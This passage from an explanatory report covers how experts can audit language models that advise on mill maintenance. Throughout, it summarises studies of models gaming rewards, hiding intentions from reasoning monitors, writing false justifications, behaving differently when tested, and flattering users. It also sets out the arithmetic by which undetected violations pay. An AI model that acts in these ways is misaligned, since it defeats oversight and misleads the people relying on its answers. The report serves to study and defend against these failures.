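Retrieval gives domain experts something concrete to correct. If the chatbot quotes an outdated manual, an expert can have the manual replaced, and the next answer can use the new version without retraining. Experts can also test whether the model uses the passage it quotes. For example, if a manual gives a bolt's tightening torque as 80 newton-metres, engineers can change the figure to 95 in a test copy and ask again. If the chatbot still answers 80, it is probably relying on something it learned in training,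 and the quoted passage does not explain its answer.

The demonstrator ran on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service. A company that rents a model this way usually can't apply the right-reasons penalty, but it can still change the documents, the instructions and the test questions.

### Corrections in words

Suppose a language model reads technicians' notes and recommends whether to stop a mill. Colleagues call one senior technician only to serious cases, and she initials all her notes. The model learns to use her initials as a shortcut, like the paper tags on the circuit boards, and recommends a stop whenever it sees them. But it writes that "the rising temperature suggests a worn bearing".

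An expert who has noticed this can write, "The initials only show who wrote the note. Judge the bearing by its temperature and vibration." Engineers could add this comment to the model's standing instructions, which is quick but leaves the model unchanged. They could also have the model revise its answer using the comment, ask the expert to check the revised answer, and train the model on that answer.

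Experts can also correct a language model's reasoning by marking each step as right or wrong. Engineers then train a second model to predict these marks and use its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested written criticism as training material. They trained models to critique flawed solutions to mathematics problems instead of imitating correct ones. These models did 4% to 10% better on six mathematics tests than models trained by imitation. On most tests, one of them, trained on only 50,000 critiques, matched or beat a model trained on more than 2 million examples.

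This suggests that a written correction can teach a model more than a correct answer alone. But another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the 50,000 critiques, far more than a few maintenance planners could write. The experiment also had no planted shortcut, so it doesn't show that a comment about initials would stop a model from using them.

A more basic problem with step-by-step marking is that a step can be correct even if the model didn't rely on it. The sentence about the rising temperature may be true, and an expert would then mark it as right even though the initials determined the recommendation. In mathematics, correct steps prove the answer whether or not the model relied on them, but they can't prove a maintenance recommendation in the same way. Marking steps can therefore improve the argument without changing what the model responds to.

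Counterexamples avoid this problem because they change the input. Engineers can train the model on copies of both routine and serious notes, with and without the initials. This part of explanatory training should carry over with little change if the company can train the model. It is still an open question how many such corrections a large language model needs from real experts.

### What written reasoning leaves out

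Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer. They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases on average and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often produced made-up justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

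These figures may make the reasoning look worse than it is. Exame also reports a 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The stricter hint test is still the relevant one for an expert looking for shortcuts, because a planner can't object to initials that the reasoning never mentions, however much they influenced the steps.

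The company can run the same kind of test on its own notes. Engineers take 100 notes signed with the initials, delete the initials and run the model again. A language model's output is often partly random, so the engineers also need to rerun the unchanged notes. If the recommendation changes for 6 of the unchanged notes and 40 of the edited ones, the initials probably account for about 34 of the changes. If only 5 of the 100 explanations mentioned the initials, most of the explanations for the affected notes left out a cue that influenced the recommendation.

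Future models may write down even less of what they compute. *The Information*, as quoted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, reported that OpenAI is using recurrent depth, a technique that can make written reasoning less faithful and harder to monitor. It had not seen this problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model.

### A training run that penalised the reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI researchers warned against penalising a model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how engineers score its work. For example, a programming model may make a test pass without fixing the fault. A second model that read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. But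 when the researchers trained the first model too hard against this monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

Google later saw something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

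| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but its wording had changed much more than its behaviour. Suppose it had 100 reward hacks at the start and that actual hacks rose in line with the signs of them, to 126. Silent hacks would then have grown from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

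This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is likely why the model stopped mentioning it. A heatmap fails in the same way when it stops highlighting a tag that the model still uses, but fluent reasoning is more dangerous because it is easier to believe than a heatmap.

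Explanatory training therefore needs a different rule for language models. Experts should use the reasoning to find faults, but engineers should correct them through the inputs and answers. Google describes a similar rule in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, saying it avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Such a rule conflicts with step-by-step marking, which rewards the reasoning. A company that marks steps anyway should keep some edited notes out of training and check whether the proportion of unmentioned cues rises.

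Reasoning may become dishonest even if training doesn't score it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a model that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the model completes 60% of tasks when it obeys the rules and 90% when it breaks them, and the reward and penalty are both 1. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rules earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for obeying them. In this example, training favours violations as long as the monitor catches fewer than 30% of them.

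Reasoning that concludes "this rule doesn't apply here" leads to the actions that earn more reward, so training can favour that reasoning too, even if nobody scores it. Baum analyses the incentives but doesn't measure how often this happens. A company needs to fix a reward that favours the wrong action, because experts can't rely on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

### Looking inside the model

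Explanation review needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own explanation of its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. They trained a second network to express the model's internal activity as a small number of active features, most of which respond to something a person can name. They then mapped how the features influence each other and the output, and tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

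One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. Some features estimated the size of the result while others worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1. A reviewer who had only this written explanation would have approved a procedure that the model doesn't appear to use.

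A domain expert could take part in such a review, much as with SemanticLens, by working out what the passages that most strongly activate a feature have in common. The expert doesn't need to understand the network, but does need to know the plant well enough to recognise, for example, that the passages are all notes signed with the senior technician's initials. The engineers can then suppress the feature and count how many recommendations change.

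Tracing the influences still requires specialists. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a reviewer can't conclude that a model is sound just because a map shows nothing wrong.

The closest equivalent to a review with planted faults is an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score language models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and didn't find the objective.

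This is encouraging for the review stage, especially compared with the studies in which people rated models from heatmaps. But there were only four teams, all made up of AI researchers who knew that something was wrong. A company that rents a model is also usually in the fourth team's position. It should ask its supplier what internal review it has done, and do its own by varying the questions.

### What experts can test with questions

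*Why models task game* shows that changing what a model believes about its situation can help explain why it pursues a good score instead of doing the task as intended. In DeepSeek v4 Pro, beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points all influenced this behaviour, known as task gaming. Task gaming can therefore stay hidden in a review where every question makes it obvious that experts will check the answer.

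Domain experts are well placed to write these variations. They could give the model three versions of a maintenance note: one unchanged, one adding that an engineer will inspect the machine today, and one adding that nobody will look at it for a month. The bearing's condition is the same in all three, so the model's diagnosis shouldn't change, although its advice about when to stop the mill may reasonably differ.

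The review itself can affect the results if the model recognises it. Exame describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Writing this doesn't prove that a model behaved differently. Still, experts should use real work orders, with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, because the model may more easily recognise an artificially tidy case as a test.

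Reviewers should also be careful about when they read the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check records of another model's actions in a simulated security task. The checker missed 51% of the records that contained a violation when it was given the other model's full reasoning, compared with 19% when it was given none. According to Exame, OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation for the difference. Exame also mentions other tests where reading the reasoning helped.

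Both models came from the same company and may share blind spots, so human experts might do better. This needs testing, because people can also find a persuasive explanation hard to resist. A sensible precaution is to have experts judge the recommendation first, then read the reasoning and record whether they changed their minds. The company could try this on notes with known outcomes to see which changes of mind were for the better.

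In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning may be a better sign than clear, well-mannered reasoning. Messy text suggests that training put little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The argument is plausible, but experts need to understand what they read. A company shouldn't train the reasoning to be more readable. If experts need a simpler version, a separate program can write a summary, and the company should keep the original for testing.

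### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In operation, a chatbot can collect far more feedback than an anomaly dashboard, because users can rate every answer with one click. Such ratings can also make a model worse, as happened with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

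OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from flattering people, and adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The ratings were therefore one likely cause among several, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

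For example, suppose operators in a plant ask an assistant whether a part is faulty, and their own first guess is right 70% of the time. One assistant always agrees with them, and another is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. If operators give a thumbs-up whenever the assistant agrees with them, the first gets a 100% approval rate. The second agrees with them only when it and the operators are both right or both wrong, so its approval rate is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 64%. Training on these ratings would favour the first assistant, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

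If operators rated the answers after a crew had opened the machine, the scores would be 70% and 85%, with the better assistant scoring higher. The interactive validation stage therefore applies to language models only if the company separates what users liked from what turned out to be true. The company could use the buttons to ask whether an answer was clear and whether it led to the right repair, leaving the second question open until the repair is finished. Ratings also cover only answers the assistant gave, and only those that users chose to rate, so they have the same gaps as verdicts on alerts.

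Reviewers had a chance to stop the GPT-4o update, since some expert testers felt before its release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

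Explanation review should turn suspicions like the testers' discomfort into tests. An expert can easily test this one by asking the same question twice, once adding "I think it's the bearing" and once "I think it's the coupling", and counting how often the diagnosis follows the suggestion. A company could run a few hundred such pairs before every update, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

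The quick withdrawal also shows that a language model can be rolled back if someone still has the old version. A plant that rents its model may have no control over this, so it should arrange with the supplier to stay on a fixed version until its own tests are finished. It is also unclear whether operators' feedback on a chatbot's explanations, as opposed to its answers, would help improve the chatbot, because operators may reward the explanations that sound most like their own.
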